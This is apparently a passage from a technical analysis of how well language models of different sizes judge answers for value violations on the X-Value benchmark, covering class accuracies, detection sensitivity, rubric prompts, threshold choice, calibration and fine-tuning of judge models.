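| 2B | 52.60% | 97.67% | 28.07% | 69.60 | 62.9% | 1.41 | 1.29 |
| 4B | 64.21% | 96.95% | 46.39% | 50.56 | 71.7% | 1.78 | 0.98 |
| 9B | 63.07% | 97.73% | 44.21% | 53.52 | 71.0% | 1.86 | 1.07 |
| 27B | 66.76% | 97.25% | 50.16% | 47.09 | 73.7% | 1.92 | 0.96 |
| 35B-A3B | 63.75% | 97.67% | 45.29% | 52.38 | 71.5% | 1.87 | 1.05 |
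| 122B-A10B | 66.13% | 97.67% | 48.96% | 48.71 | 73.3% | 1.96 | 1.01 |
| 397B-A17B | 70.15% | 96.89% | 55.59% | 41.30 | 76.2% | 2.01 | 0.86 |

The gap is 28 points smaller for the largest model than for the smallest. Almost all of this change is in Acc1, since Acc0 stays within a single point across the series. This suggests that the smaller gap does not mean larger models are less biased toward "appropriate".

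### Better detection at a nearly fixed false-alarm rate

Chen and colleagues see the small models default to "appropriate". If larger models did this less often but were no better at telling appropriate answers from inappropriate ones, they would catch more violations and also flag more appropriate answers.

Three of the models have the same Acc0, 97.67%, so their detection rates can be compared directly. Each wrongly flagged about 39 appropriate answers. The 2B model caught 863 violations, the 35B-A3B model 1,393 and the 122B-A10B model 1,506. The two larger models therefore detect more at the same false-positive rate, regardless of how the distributions behind their verdicts are shaped.

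The other four models flagged between 38 and 52 appropriate answers. If all seven models had the same false-alarm rate and judged separate samples, their counts would typically vary by about this much, so the published figures don't clearly show that the rate depends on size. Since all seven judged the same answers, comparing their verdicts answer by answer could still reveal a small difference.

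A lower threshold alone would not account for the difference between the 2B model and the largest model, 397B-A17B. On the equal-width curve, the 2B model could reach the largest model's Acc1 of 55.59% by lowering its threshold, but it would then flag about 10% of the appropriate answers (171), compared with the 52 that the largest model flagged.

On the same curve, the largest model would catch about 51% of the violations at the 2B model's false-alarm rate of 2.33%, which would leave a gap of 47 points. By this estimate, better detection accounts for about four fifths of the fall in the gap, and a slightly lower threshold accounts for the rest. If the curve has the lowest slope that Cacioli found on trivia questions (0.52), detection accounts for nearly nine tenths.

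The criterion c nevertheless falls from 1.29 to 0.86, which looks like a large drop in reluctance to flag. The reason is that the midpoint from which c is measured moves when detection improves. The criterion can be written as

$$c = -z(F) - \frac{d'}{2}$$

where −z(F) is the height of the threshold above the average appropriate answer. For the 2B model this gives 1.99 − 0.70, and for the 397B-A17B model 1.86 − 1.00. The threshold itself moved by only about 0.13 standard deviations. Most of the fall in c comes from the second term, because the average violation now lies further from the average appropriate answer.

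Labeling errors could also explain a nearly constant false-alarm rate. If the seven models flag largely the same 40 or so answers, some of these may be violations that the annotators overlooked. An evaluator with each model's verdicts should count how many models flagged each answer labeled appropriate, and have new annotators recheck the answers that most models flagged.

### The step from 2B to 4B

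Acc1 rises by 18.3 points between the 2B and 4B models, two thirds of the rise across the whole series. From 4B to 397B-A17B, total parameters grow almost a hundredfold and Acc1 rises another 9.2 points, or about 1.4 points for each doubling of parameters. If that rate continued, gaining ten more points would require a model more than a hundred times larger than the largest in the series.

The 4B model also catches harder violations. The three models used to select the samples had unanimously flagged about 950 answers. The 2B model caught 863 violations, which could all be among those 950. The 4B model caught 1,427, so at least 477 of them were in answers that the three models had disagreed about or had all passed. For the 397B-A17B model, the minimum is 760.

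Chen and colleagues conclude that a model needs a certain capacity to judge values meaningfully. That may be right, but the series includes only one model below 4B, which is not enough to establish a threshold. The 2B model could be weak for reasons specific to it, such as trouble with the output format or confusion between the codes 0 and 1. A preference for the digit 0 would not fully explain its result. If the 2B model flagged as many appropriate answers as the 4B model does, it would catch about 32% of the violations on the equal-width curve, still far from 46%.

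The simplest way to test for a capacity threshold is to add models of about 1B and 3B parameters and rerun the 2B model with the codes swapped. If Acc1 rises smoothly from 1B to 4B, there is no threshold.

### Why the 4B model beats the 9B model

The 4B model's overall accuracy is 1.14 points higher than the 9B model's, a difference of 54 answers. It caught 67 more violations but also flagged 13 more appropriate answers. Its d′ is lower, 1.78 against 1.86, so its higher accuracy might come from a lower threshold for flagging answers on a test set where most samples are violations.

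The two measures are hard to reconcile because d′ depends heavily on those 13 answers. The difference in d′ is smaller than its standard error of about 0.10. The comparison also depends on the shape of the evidence distributions. If they have equal widths, the 9B model would catch 49% of the violations at the 4B model's false-alarm rate, compared with 46% for the 4B model. With a slope of 0.52, it would catch 47%, about the same as the 4B model.

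A paired test, like the earlier comparison of prompt wordings, would use more of the information. Let u now be the number of samples that only the 4B model got right and v the number that only the 9B model got right. McNemar's test, the standard test for such pairs, computes

$$z = \frac{u - v}{\sqrt{u + v}}$$

and treats a value beyond about ±1.96 as significant at the 5% level. The published accuracies fix u − v at 54 but leave u + v unknown. The lead would be significant if the models' verdicts differed on fewer than 759 of the 4,750 samples. The true number could be as low as 80, and it would be about 1,600 if the models' errors were unrelated within each class. Models from one family probably make many of the same errors, but the accuracies don't show how many.

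The evaluator should run the test on each class separately, because a pooled test compares overall accuracy, which at X-Value's class share favours the model that flags more. On the violations alone, the 4B model's lead of 67 would be significant if the two models disagreed on fewer than about 1,170 of them. That seems likely, since the models would disagree on only about 1,500 even if their errors were unrelated. The evaluator therefore needs the labels, each model's verdict on each sample, and preferably several runs per model, because a lead of 54 answers could partly reflect randomness in the models' outputs.

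### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

The 2B, 4B, 9B and 27B models are dense, so they use every parameter to process each token (a word or part of a word). The other three are mixture-of-experts models. Some of their layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each token. Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B stores 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token. It therefore needs as much memory as a dense 35B model, but its computation per token is closer to that of a dense 3B model.

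The dense 27B model is 3 points more accurate than the 35B-A3B model and slightly ahead of the 122B-A10B model. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that, for mixture-of-experts models on this task, the number of active parameters matters more than the total.

The largest model doesn't fit that explanation well. It uses 17 billion parameters at a time, fewer than the dense 27B model, but its detection rate for violations is 5.4 percentage points higher. The total parameter count seems to matter too. Engineers sometimes estimate the dense equivalent of a mixture-of-experts model as the geometric mean of its total and active parameter counts, and the next table sorts the models by that estimate.

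| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Geometric mean | Acc1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 28.1% |
| 4B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 46.4% |
| 9B | 9 | 9 | 9 | 44.2% |
| 35B-A3B | 35 | 3 | 10 | 45.3% |
| 27B | 27 | 27 | 27 | 50.2% |
| 122B-A10B | 122 | 10 | 35 | 49.0% |
| 397B-A17B | 397 | 17 | 82 | 55.6% |

In this order, the only exceptions to a steady rise are the 4B model, which is a point or two ahead of the next two models, and the near-tie between the 27B and 122B-A10B models. Seven models are too few to justify preferring one formula over another. These results also don't isolate the effect of architecture, which would require comparing dense and mixture-of-experts models trained on the same data in the same way.

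The evidence for the dense model's advantage also depends on the measure. Its 3-point lead in overall accuracy over the 35B-A3B model is about three standard errors, even without a paired test. The dense model caught 150 more violations and flagged 7 more appropriate answers. But if the widths are equal, lowering the 35B-A3B model's threshold just enough to add 7 false positives would also have caught about 87 more violations. The two models' d′ values, 1.92 and 1.87, differ by well under the sampling error.

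### Languages and class shares

Chen and colleagues also report that larger models perform more evenly across languages. The 2B model's overall accuracy ranges from 45% in Korean and Chinese to 69% in Spanish, a gap of 24 points. The largest model's gap is 13 points.

A good part of this could come from differences in the share of appropriate answers. If that share were 30 percentage points higher in one language than in another, the 2B model's accuracy would differ by 21 points between them and the largest model's by 12, even if each model judged both languages equally well.

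There is good evidence that the shares of appropriate and inappropriate samples vary by language. The 2B model does best in Spanish and Urdu, the two languages where GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did worst when the rubric prompt made them flag too much. A larger share of appropriate answers raises a lenient judge's accuracy and lowers a strict judge's. If each model's accuracy on each class were the same in every language, about a quarter of the Chinese samples and about half of the Spanish ones would be appropriate.

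The gains from a larger model still seem to differ between languages. From the 2B to the 4B model, accuracy rose by 23 points in Chinese and 3 in Spanish. With those class shares, the same rise in Acc1 in both languages would have added about 14 points in Chinese and 9 in Spanish. The 2B model therefore probably missed an especially large share of the Chinese violations, but confirming this would require Acc0 and Acc1 for each language. Each language has at most 350 samples, so its Acc1 would be uncertain by about six or seven points either way.

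### How far the Qwen pattern extends

All seven results come from one family and one prompt, and Chen and colleagues did not test any of the smaller models with the rubric prompt. They ran Qwen-3.5-Plus, the family's commercial model, with the definition-only prompt, and it had an Acc0 of 97.01%, an Acc1 of 54.89% and a gap of 42.12 points. These figures are so close to those of the 397B-A17B model that they add little independent evidence, but they show the gap remains large in a model meant for demanding commercial use.

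Large models from other companies have smaller gaps with the same prompt, but they also flag more appropriate answers, so the smaller gaps don't necessarily mean better detection. The last two columns of the table estimate what each model would catch if its threshold were set to flag 3% of the appropriate answers.

| Model | Acc0 | Acc1 | Gap | Acc1 at 3% false alarms, slope 1 | Acc1 at 3% false alarms, slope 0.52 |
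|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 97.0% | 46.4% | 50.6 | 46% | 46% |
| Qwen-3.5-397B-A17B | 96.9% | 55.6% | 41.3 | 55% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.5% | 68.4% | 20.0 | 42% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.5% | 68.9% | 20.6 | 45% | 57% |

With equal widths (slope 1), GPT-5.4 would detect slightly fewer violations than a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. With a slope of 0.52, it would match the largest Qwen model. The estimates for the Qwen models hardly change, because their false-alarm rates are already close to 3%.

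This is why d′ comparisons are fairly safe within the Qwen series but not between families. When violations vary more than appropriate answers, the same model gets a higher d′ if it judges strictly than if it judges leniently, so GPT-5.4's d′ of 1.68 and the 4B model's 1.78 cannot be ranked. Graded scores would settle the ranking. The verdicts alone show only that GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 flag more readily than the Qwen models.

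### Small models that flag too much

A small model can also make the opposite error and flag too much. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) gave several models a written content policy and a text and asked whether the text broke the policy. Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model from Meta, caught 96% of the hate speech (recall), but only 59% of its flags were correct (precision). Across all six test sets with reported results, its recall was between 87% and 96% and its precision between 33% and 62%.

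Recall is the same as Acc1, but precision does not give Acc0 unless the class shares are known. The two are linked by

$$1 - \text{Acc0} = \text{Acc1} \cdot \frac{1 - \text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \cdot \frac{w_1}{w_0}$$

For Llama-3.1-8B on hate speech, the false-alarm rate is 0.67 times the ratio of violations to acceptable texts. The model's gap is negative if violations make up more than about 6% of the test set, which is very likely in a set built to test detection. The next table assumes half the texts are violations, and a different share would change the Acc0 column.

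| Model | Precision | Acc1 | Acc0 if half are violations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 96% | 33% | −63 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 68% | 98% | 54% | −44 |
| CoPE-A-9B | 89% | 93% | 89% | −4 |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 78% | 98% | +20 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 88% | 64% | 91% | +27 |

Four of these models have 8 or 9 billion parameters, and their gaps range from −63 to +27. Meta made one of them, LlamaGuard3-8B, by training Llama-3.1-8B further as a safety classifier. The size stayed the same, but the errors changed from mostly false positives to mostly misses. The comparison is imperfect because LlamaGuard has its own fixed categories of harm, which Chakrabarti and colleagues had to match to their policies.

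A large model's accuracy can be as uneven across the two classes as a small model's. On harassment, GPT-4o had a precision of 100% and a recall of 17%. Because it had practically no false positives, its Acc0 must be close to 100% at any ordinary class share. The gap between its Acc0 and its recall is therefore about 83 points, larger than the gap for Qwen-3.5-2B on X-Value. On toxic speech, GPT-4o had a recall of 89% and a precision of 64%. The policy and the kind of text can evidently change which way a model errs.

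CoPE-A-9B shows what training can do without increasing a model's size. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B on many contradictory policies, so that the same text could violate one policy and be acceptable under another. To succeed, the model has to apply the policy in the prompt rather than learn what usually counts as offensive. On policies and texts held back from training, its F1 on hate speech was 91%, compared with 87% for GPT-4o, but on Ethos, a hate-speech set from other researchers, both scored 84%.

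These results show that small models don't always pass too much. They are compatible with the X-Value results because the tasks differ. The CoPE policies list what is forbidden, what is exempt and how to handle borderline cases, while the definition-only prompt gives a short standard. A list of forbidden things may make a small model more likely to flag text. The CoPE texts are all in English, and a moderation tool built on GPT-4 produced most of their labels, with people reviewing the cases where two wordings of a policy led to different verdicts.

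### Size comparisons without class accuracies

Several other studies test small models on related tasks but do not report accuracy separately for each class. *Evaluating Bias Detection in Lightweight LLMs* (Bryskina, Songailaitė and Mandravickaitė, 2026) tested eleven open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on classifying 8,745 sentences as biased or unbiased. None exceeded 70% accuracy. The three Qwen3 models were the least accurate, at 30%, 43% and 50% from smallest to largest. According to the paper, these models tend to call sentences unbiased.

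The printed scores cannot all be right. Qwen3-4B has a recall of 94.3% and a precision of 30.8%. With 54.5% of the sentences labelled biased, those two figures imply more false positives than there are negative sentences, whichever class is treated as positive. In every row, the accuracy column also equals, within rounding, true positives divided by the sum of true positives, false positives and false negatives. That formula leaves out correctly classified negatives, so the column is not ordinary accuracy.

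The precision and recall columns may have been swapped. Swapping them back would make every row possible, and the Qwen3 results would match the description in the text. The models with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters would have an Acc1 of 31%, 44% and 52% and an Acc0 of 98%, 95% and 94%, much like the Qwen-3.5 series on X-Value. Only the original counts could confirm this guess, so it should not be cited as a replication.

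F1 stays the same if precision and recall are swapped, so it is safer to compare. It rises with size in the Qwen3 models (0.47, 0.60 and 0.67) and in the two Ministral models. In the Gemma 3 family, the 4B model scores highest at 0.81, followed by the 27B model at 0.79 and the 12B model at 0.76. Some labels are also doubtful. For example, "Bob had a hard time trying to learn how to cook" is labeled a gender stereotype, and a careful judge could disagree.

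*Fairness is Not Silence* (Manduru and Domeniconi, 2025) studied nine models with 0.5 to 5 billion parameters on BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. A typical question describes a slim patient and an overweight one and asks which has unhealthy habits. The options are the stereotyped answer, the opposite answer and "unknown", which is correct when the text gives no further information. BBQ tests the models' own answers rather than their ability to detect violations, so the study has no Acc0 or Acc1.

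The Qwen2.5 models had bias scores close to zero but also very low F1 scores, about 16% on the questions without enough information to answer. Manduru and Domeniconi call it "vacuous neutrality" when a model looks fair because it answers at random or evasively. They found that Qwen2.5 chose option A too often at every size.

The F1 scores suggest an even simpler pattern, in which nearly every recorded answer is A. A model that always answered A would be right about a third of the time, because the options are shuffled, and its F1 averaged over the three options would be about 16.7%. The 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B models also have identical scores, to the last printed digit, in all eleven categories of these questions. Models of different sizes are unlikely to match so exactly unless they gave nearly the same answer every time or the scoring program recorded A whenever it could not read the answer.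 Always choosing A would also produce a bias score near zero, since A is the stereotyped option no more often than the others.

Small models can avoid this failure. Phi-3.5-mini, one of the larger models in the study, scored between 68% and 94% on the same questions. Gemma 3 1B scored higher than Gemma 3 4B when information was missing, but the 4B model was about twice as accurate when the text gave the answer.

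*RELIANCE* (Balloli, Chi and colleagues, 2026) found little benefit from using larger models. Clinicians labelled 409 passages from TikTok videos about pregnancy as accurate or inaccurate and as harmful or harmless. Four Qwen models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters then judged the passages, and most performance measures changed little across the four sizes. Balloli and colleagues conclude that better training data would help more than larger models.

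The class imbalance makes the flat trend hard to interpret. Only 16.24% of the passages are harmful, so a judge that called everything harmless would be 83.76% accurate, slightly above Qwen3-14B's 82.46%. An 18-point rise in Acc1, like the one between 2B and 4B on X-Value, would add only about 3 points of overall accuracy here, or about 12 passages.

Recall is a better guide, and it was apparently also flat, but it depends on about 66 harmful passages. With so few, a difference in recall between two models has a margin of error of up to 17 points if the test ignores that both models judged the same passages. Even the step from 2B to 4B on X-Value would be barely detectable. With 600 violations, the margin would be under 6 points, and a paired test would usually reduce it further.

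## Correcting a model that passes too much

An evaluator who has to keep the same judge can change its prompt, move its threshold, calibrate its label probabilities or fine-tune it. The first three mostly change how readily the judge flags answers as violations. Fine-tuning can also make the judge better at telling violations from appropriate answers, but requires far more labelled data.

Judges commonly accept too much. Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness bias, and *Judging the Judges* (2024) calls it leniency bias. The 2024 paper measures it with a model that matches the exam example for Youden's J. A judge gives the right verdict with probability P_c, which equals J, and otherwise answers "correct" with probability P₊. Llama2-70B had a P_c of 0.66 and a P₊ of 0.99, which means about 100% accuracy on correct answers and 66% on wrong ones. JudgeLM-7B, a model trained for judging,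 had almost the same P_c (0.68) but a P₊ of 0.19, so it tended to reject answers instead, with 74% accuracy on correct answers and 94% on wrong ones. Correcting only Qwen-3.5-2B's bias would still leave it a weak judge, because its P_c is only 0.26.

### A more detailed prompt

With X-Value's rubric prompt, the model itself classifies the issue before judging the checkpoints. The sentence-level checkpoints come with an example of a passing answer and a failing one. The prompt requires no training or access to probabilities, but it uses more computation per answer.

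Chen and colleagues ran ten large models with both prompts. In the table, each arrow goes from the result with the definition-only prompt to the result with the rubric. Balanced accuracy and d′ are calculated from the published class accuracies.

| Model | Acc0 | Acc1 | Gap | Balanced accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 93.3 → 89.7 | 56.4 → 72.5 | +36.9 → +17.2 | 74.9 → 81.1 | 1.66 → 1.86 |
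| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.9 → 89.3 | 57.9 → 74.6 | +36.9 → +14.7 | 76.4 → 81.9 | 1.83 → 1.90 |
| Qwen-3.5-Plus | 97.0 → 87.7 | 54.9 → 78.0 | +42.1 → +9.7 | 76.0 → 82.9 | 2.01 → 1.93 |
| GLM-5.1 | 89.9 → 83.8 | 66.3 → 76.2 | +23.7 → +7.6 | 78.1 → 80.0 | 1.70 → 1.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.9 → 77.7 | 60.0 → 83.4 | +32.0 → −5.7 | 75.9 → 80.5 | 1.65 → 1.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93.9 → 78.0 | 56.9 → 85.1 | +37.0 → −7.0 | 75.4 → 81.5 | 1.72 → 1.81 |
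| Kimi-K2.6 | 92.8 → 75.0 | 58.3 → 82.5 | +34.6 → −7.5 | 75.5 → 78.8 | 1.67 → 1.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.5 → 57.8 | 68.9 → 94.7 | +20.6 → −36.9 | 79.2 → 76.3 | 1.75 → 1.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.5 → 55.4 | 68.4 → 93.1 | +20.0 → −37.8 | 78.4 → 74.2 | 1.68 → 1.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.3 → 36.9 | 57.5 → 94.9 | +34.8 → −58.0 | 74.9 → 65.9 | 1.62 → 1.30 |

The rubric made every model flag more samples. For eight of the ten, d′ (how well a model tells the two classes apart) changed by less than 0.1, which sampling error alone could produce. It clearly rose for Seed-2.0-Pro and clearly fell for GPT-5.2.

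A lower threshold explains most of Qwen-3.5-Plus's improvement with the rubric, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign of strong structured reasoning about values. On the equal-width curve through the model's definition-only result, a threshold low enough to produce the rubric's Acc0 would give an Acc1 of 80%, and the rubric gave 78%. If violations vary much more than appropriate answers (a slope of 0.52), lowering the threshold to reach the same Acc0 would give an Acc1 of only 69%, and the other nine points would be a real improvement from the rubric. Some real improvement would be unsurprising, because the annotators used the same checkpoints to create the labels.

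Overall accuracy rose by 4 to 13 points for all ten models, so it doesn't show the decline in the last three in the table. GPT-5.2's overall accuracy rose from 69.78% to 74.47%, while its balanced accuracy fell by nine points. Overall accuracy rose because the model caught about 1,150 more violations and rejected only about 930 more appropriate answers. The gain would vanish if violations made up less than 60% of the samples. With 10% violations, GPT-5.2's overall accuracy would drop from 89% to 43%.

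Even for Qwen-3.5-Plus, where the rubric works comparatively well, it would add about 920 false positives while catching 23 more violations in 10,000 answers with a 1% violation rate. Using it is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 40 times as bad as a false positive.

Models make different errors when they use the rubric. In Spanish, GPT-5.4 required opposing views on reproductive rights and gender equality, where the annotators saw a settled consensus. It also treated critical references to Nazi eugenics laws as harmful. Claude Opus 4.6, judging Urdu answers about gender equality, often classified consensus issues as pluralism issues, so it applied the wrong checkpoints. Gemini 3 Flash still passed too much. It accepted an Indonesian answer that explained, without criticism, how foreign gangs recruit young people into drug trafficking.

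Nobody has published rubric results for the small Qwen models. If the rubric lowered the 2B model's threshold as much as it lowered Qwen-3.5-Plus's, the equal-width curve predicts an Acc0 of about 90% and an Acc1 of about 56%. But a 2B model may fail to follow a prompt with several stages, in which case d′ would fall, as it did for GPT-5.2.

### The arithmetic of the veto rule

The veto rule explains much of the over-flagging, because it compounds a judge's errors in the same way as an annotator's. If the judge wrongly fails a good answer on each of the seven checkpoints with probability p, and these errors are independent, then

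$$\text{Acc0} = (1 - p)^7$$

By this formula, GPT-5.2's Acc0 of 36.92% corresponds to a p of about 13%, compared with 8% for GPT-5.4, 3.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.9% for Qwen-3.5-Plus. To keep Acc0 at 90%, a judge needs a p of at most 1.5%.

A rule that flags an answer only after two failed checkpoints is far more forgiving:

$$\text{Acc0} = (1 - p)^7 + 7p\,(1 - p)^6$$

At a p of 5%, this rule rejects 4.4% of good answers instead of 30%. Its effect on violations depends on how many checkpoints each violation actually fails. The next table applies both rules to GPT-5.2, assuming that the model detects every real failure with the same probability and that this probability reproduces its published Acc1.

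| Rule | Acc0 | Acc1 if violations fail one checkpoint | Acc1 if they fail two | Acc1 if they fail three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One failure is enough | 37% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Two failures needed | 76% | 53% | 70% | 73% |

If violations typically fail one checkpoint, the second rule exchanges one kind of error for the other, and balanced accuracy falls slightly. If they typically fail two or three, balanced accuracy rises from 66% to between 73% and 75%. X-Value's annotations record every checkpoint, so an evaluator with the data can count the failures per violation before choosing a rule.

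Errors on different checkpoints are probably not independent. A judge that misreads a good answer may fail it on several checkpoints, and a two-failure rule would still reject it. Chen and colleagues report that, for GPT-5.4 in Spanish, some good answers failed only on negative language (checkpoint G), while others failed several checkpoints.

A two-failure rule also passes an answer whose only fault is that it incites violence. A more sensible rule would keep the veto for dangerous content and require a second failure only on checkpoints where the judge is unreliable. The check for fabricated facts (E) is a candidate, because the frontier models tended to flag too many facts as invented.

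### Moving the threshold

Moving the threshold needs a graded score for each answer and a labelled calibration set, a sample used only for choosing settings.

The usual threshold of 0.5 is often a poor choice. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety benchmark for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, the F1 of two fine-tuned safety classifiers, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, peaked at a threshold of around 0.1. For calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the maximum F1, so a peak at 0.1 suggests that these models give many violations very low scores. In *GuardNet* (2026), an ensemble of small neural networks for detecting prompt injections and jailbreaks, tuning the threshold raised F1 from 0.77 to 0.92.

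Changing the threshold has little effect on some judges. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, it barely changed the F1 of Gemma 3 27B, a general model without safety training for this task. One likely reason is that nearly all the model's scores lie close to 0 or 1, so a new threshold reclassifies few answers.

Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, compare three ways of choosing a threshold. They set a budget for the false omission rate, the share of passed items that are violations. For Qwen-3.5-2B on X-Value this rate is 57%. The rules are:

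- The naive rule takes the score at face value. With a budget of 15%, it passes everything that scores below 0.15.
- The empirical rule picks the threshold that passes the most acceptable items while keeping the rate within the budget on the calibration set.
- The certified rule, called Learn Then Test, accepts a threshold only if a statistical test shows that the true rate is probably within the budget.

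One of their judges, Qwen3Guard-0.6B, is even smaller than Qwen-3.5-2B. On Aegis, a moderation dataset where 67% of the test prompts are unsafe, the published rates correspond to whole-number counts among 191 acceptable prompts and 388 violations. Those counts give the class accuracies for a budget of 15%:

| Rule | Acc0 | Acc1 | Share of passes that are violations | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 93.2% | 71.4% | 38.4% | 2.06 |
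| Empirical | 72.8% | 92.0% | 18.2% | 2.01 |
| Certified | 60.7% | 96.1% | 11.5% | 2.04 |

The gap changes from +22 to −35 points while d′ stays the same, as the theory predicts when only the threshold changes. Only the certified rule met the budget, and it rejected 39% of the acceptable prompts to do so.

Messoudi and Mansar repeated the comparison for 47 combinations of model and dataset at six budgets from 5% to 50%, which gave 282 settings. In some settings a rule produced no usable threshold or passed nothing in the test set, so not every rule has a measurable result in every setting.

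| Rule | Measurable results | Over budget on the test set | Mean excess | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 250 | 42.0% | 7.1 points | 73.3 points |
| Empirical | 209 | 51.7% | 1.2 points | 8.6 points |
| Certified | 153 | 7.8% | 0.1 points | 3.5 points |

The empirical rule stops as close to the budget as the calibration set allows, so on new data the rate lands above the budget about half the time, usually by little. The certified rule leaves a margin. Suppose N items in the calibration set score below a candidate threshold, and K of them are violations. With a budget α, the rule computes

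$$p = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \binom{N}{k}\,\alpha^k (1 - \alpha)^{N-k}$$

which is the probability of seeing K or fewer violations if the true rate were exactly α. It accepts the threshold if p is at most 0.10. It tests the candidates in an order fixed beforehand and stops at the first one that fails, which keeps the chance of accepting any bad threshold below 10%. With a budget of 5% and 200 passes, at most 5 may be violations, where the empirical rule would tolerate 10. With no violations at all, the rule still needs 45 passes for a budget of 5% and 230 for a budget of 1%.

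At a budget of 5%, the certified rule found a threshold for only 10 of the 47 combinations. When it finds none, Messoudi and Mansar's method flags everything. Their guarantee also requires calibration data and real use to come from the same distribution, so certifying a threshold on X-Value would give little assurance about a judge that screens answers to everyday questions.

The false omission rate is a poor target when violations are rare. If 5% of answers are violations, a judge that passes everything already meets a 5% limit on the false omission rate. In that case, the evaluator should set a minimum Acc1 or minimise the expected loss.

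Adjusting the threshold can help the 2B model only to a limited extent because the model is poor at telling violations from appropriate answers. On X-Value, violations make up 57% of the answers it passes. According to the equal-width curve, it would have to flag two thirds of the appropriate answers to lower that share to 15%. A judge with a d′ of 2.0 would have to flag about 31% of them to reach the same share.

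An evaluator who sees only verdicts can count votes from several judges instead of using a graded score. Jain and colleagues had 14 models judge each piece of feedback and classified it as invalid if at least four rejected it. This caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. Even a threshold of one vote would have missed more than a quarter of the invalid feedback, because none of the 14 models rejected it. The threshold of four came from human labels, so it needs calibration data like any other.

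They also fitted a regression that jointly estimates each judge's accuracy on valid and invalid feedback and the share of each feedback-writing model's feedback that is valid. The largest error in the estimated share was 1.2 points with human labels for five of those models and 15.8 points without any human labels, compared with 2.8 points for the four-vote rule. The regression corrects the estimated share without changing individual verdicts, so it helps with comparing models but not with screening answers.

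### Calibrating the label probabilities

A score is calibrated if, among the answers to which the judge gives a 30% chance of being a violation, 30% are violations. The evaluator gets such a score from the logits, the raw values that a model computes for each possible next token. Keeping only the logits of the two labels, z₀ for "appropriate" and z₁ for "inappropriate", gives

$$P(\text{inappropriate}) = \frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_0} + e^{z_1}}$$

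Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine safety classifiers on 12 datasets this way in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. Most models were overconfident, and several gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. The expected calibration error, which is the average difference between confidence and accuracy, averaged 14.4% for the best model on user prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for the best on model responses (MD-Judge). WildGuard was poorly calibrated even where it classified well, with an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9% on prompts written to evade safety rules.

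Temperature scaling, one of the two remedies tested, does not by itself correct a judge that passes too much. It divides both logits by a constant fitted on labelled data, which makes the probabilities less extreme but never moves one across 0.5. Acc0 and Acc1 therefore stay the same unless the evaluator also changes the threshold.

Contextual calibration changes verdicts by subtracting the log-odds that the model gives for an empty input. If the model gives an empty input a 90% probability of being appropriate, the correction flags every answer whose original probability of being inappropriate exceeds 10%. The method needs no labelled data, but it flags too many answers to the extent that "appropriate" is a sensible label for an empty one. Liu and colleagues found contextual calibration very effective for prompts and temperature scaling more useful for responses, which are closer to what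 a judge assesses in X-Value.

With calibrated probabilities, the best threshold follows from the costs. If a miss is k times as bad as a false positive, the judge should flag an answer when

$$P(\text{inappropriate}) > \frac{1}{1 + k}$$

For a k of 20, the threshold is 4.8%. But the probabilities must match the share of violations in real use. If that share is 1%, rather than the 65% in X-Value, the log-odds of a violation fall by 5.2 for every answer. An answer with a 90% chance of being a violation on X-Value would then have a 4.7% chance, slightly below the threshold, so the judge should pass it. This conversion assumes that violations look the same in X-Value as in real use, and that non-violations do too.

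Calibrating a judge doesn't make it better at telling violations from acceptable answers. A judge that gave every X-Value answer a 65% chance of being a violation would be perfectly calibrated and have a d′ of zero. Messoudi and Mansar found a less extreme case when they fine-tuned a small model on StackOverflow questions, where it had to recognise relevant documents. Its area under the ROC curve rose from 0.60 to 0.81, even though its calibration error tripled from 0.05.

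### Fine-tuning

That model, Kev-0.8B, builds on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a smaller relative of the 2B model. Messoudi and Mansar trained it for 37 minutes on a single consumer graphics card with 9,988 labelled examples from several datasets. On WildGuardMix, a moderation set, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.835 to 0.934, equivalent to a rise in d′ from 1.38 to 2.13. On ATBench, which contains records of AI agents' actions, the area rose from 0.457, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.938. With a budget of 15%, the certified rule produced a threshold for the original model on one of six datasets and for the trained model on all six.

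So fine-tuning can teach a very small model to tell appropriate samples from inappropriate ones, which changing the threshold cannot do. The training and test examples came from the same datasets, though, so the model could perform much worse on other kinds of text.

An alternative that takes less training is to train only a simple classifier on a larger model's internal representation of the text. A logistic regression on the output of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, trained with 2,000 labelled examples per set for most tasks, reached 0.946 on WildGuardMix. It beat the fine-tuned Kev by small margins on three of the six datasets but was much slower.

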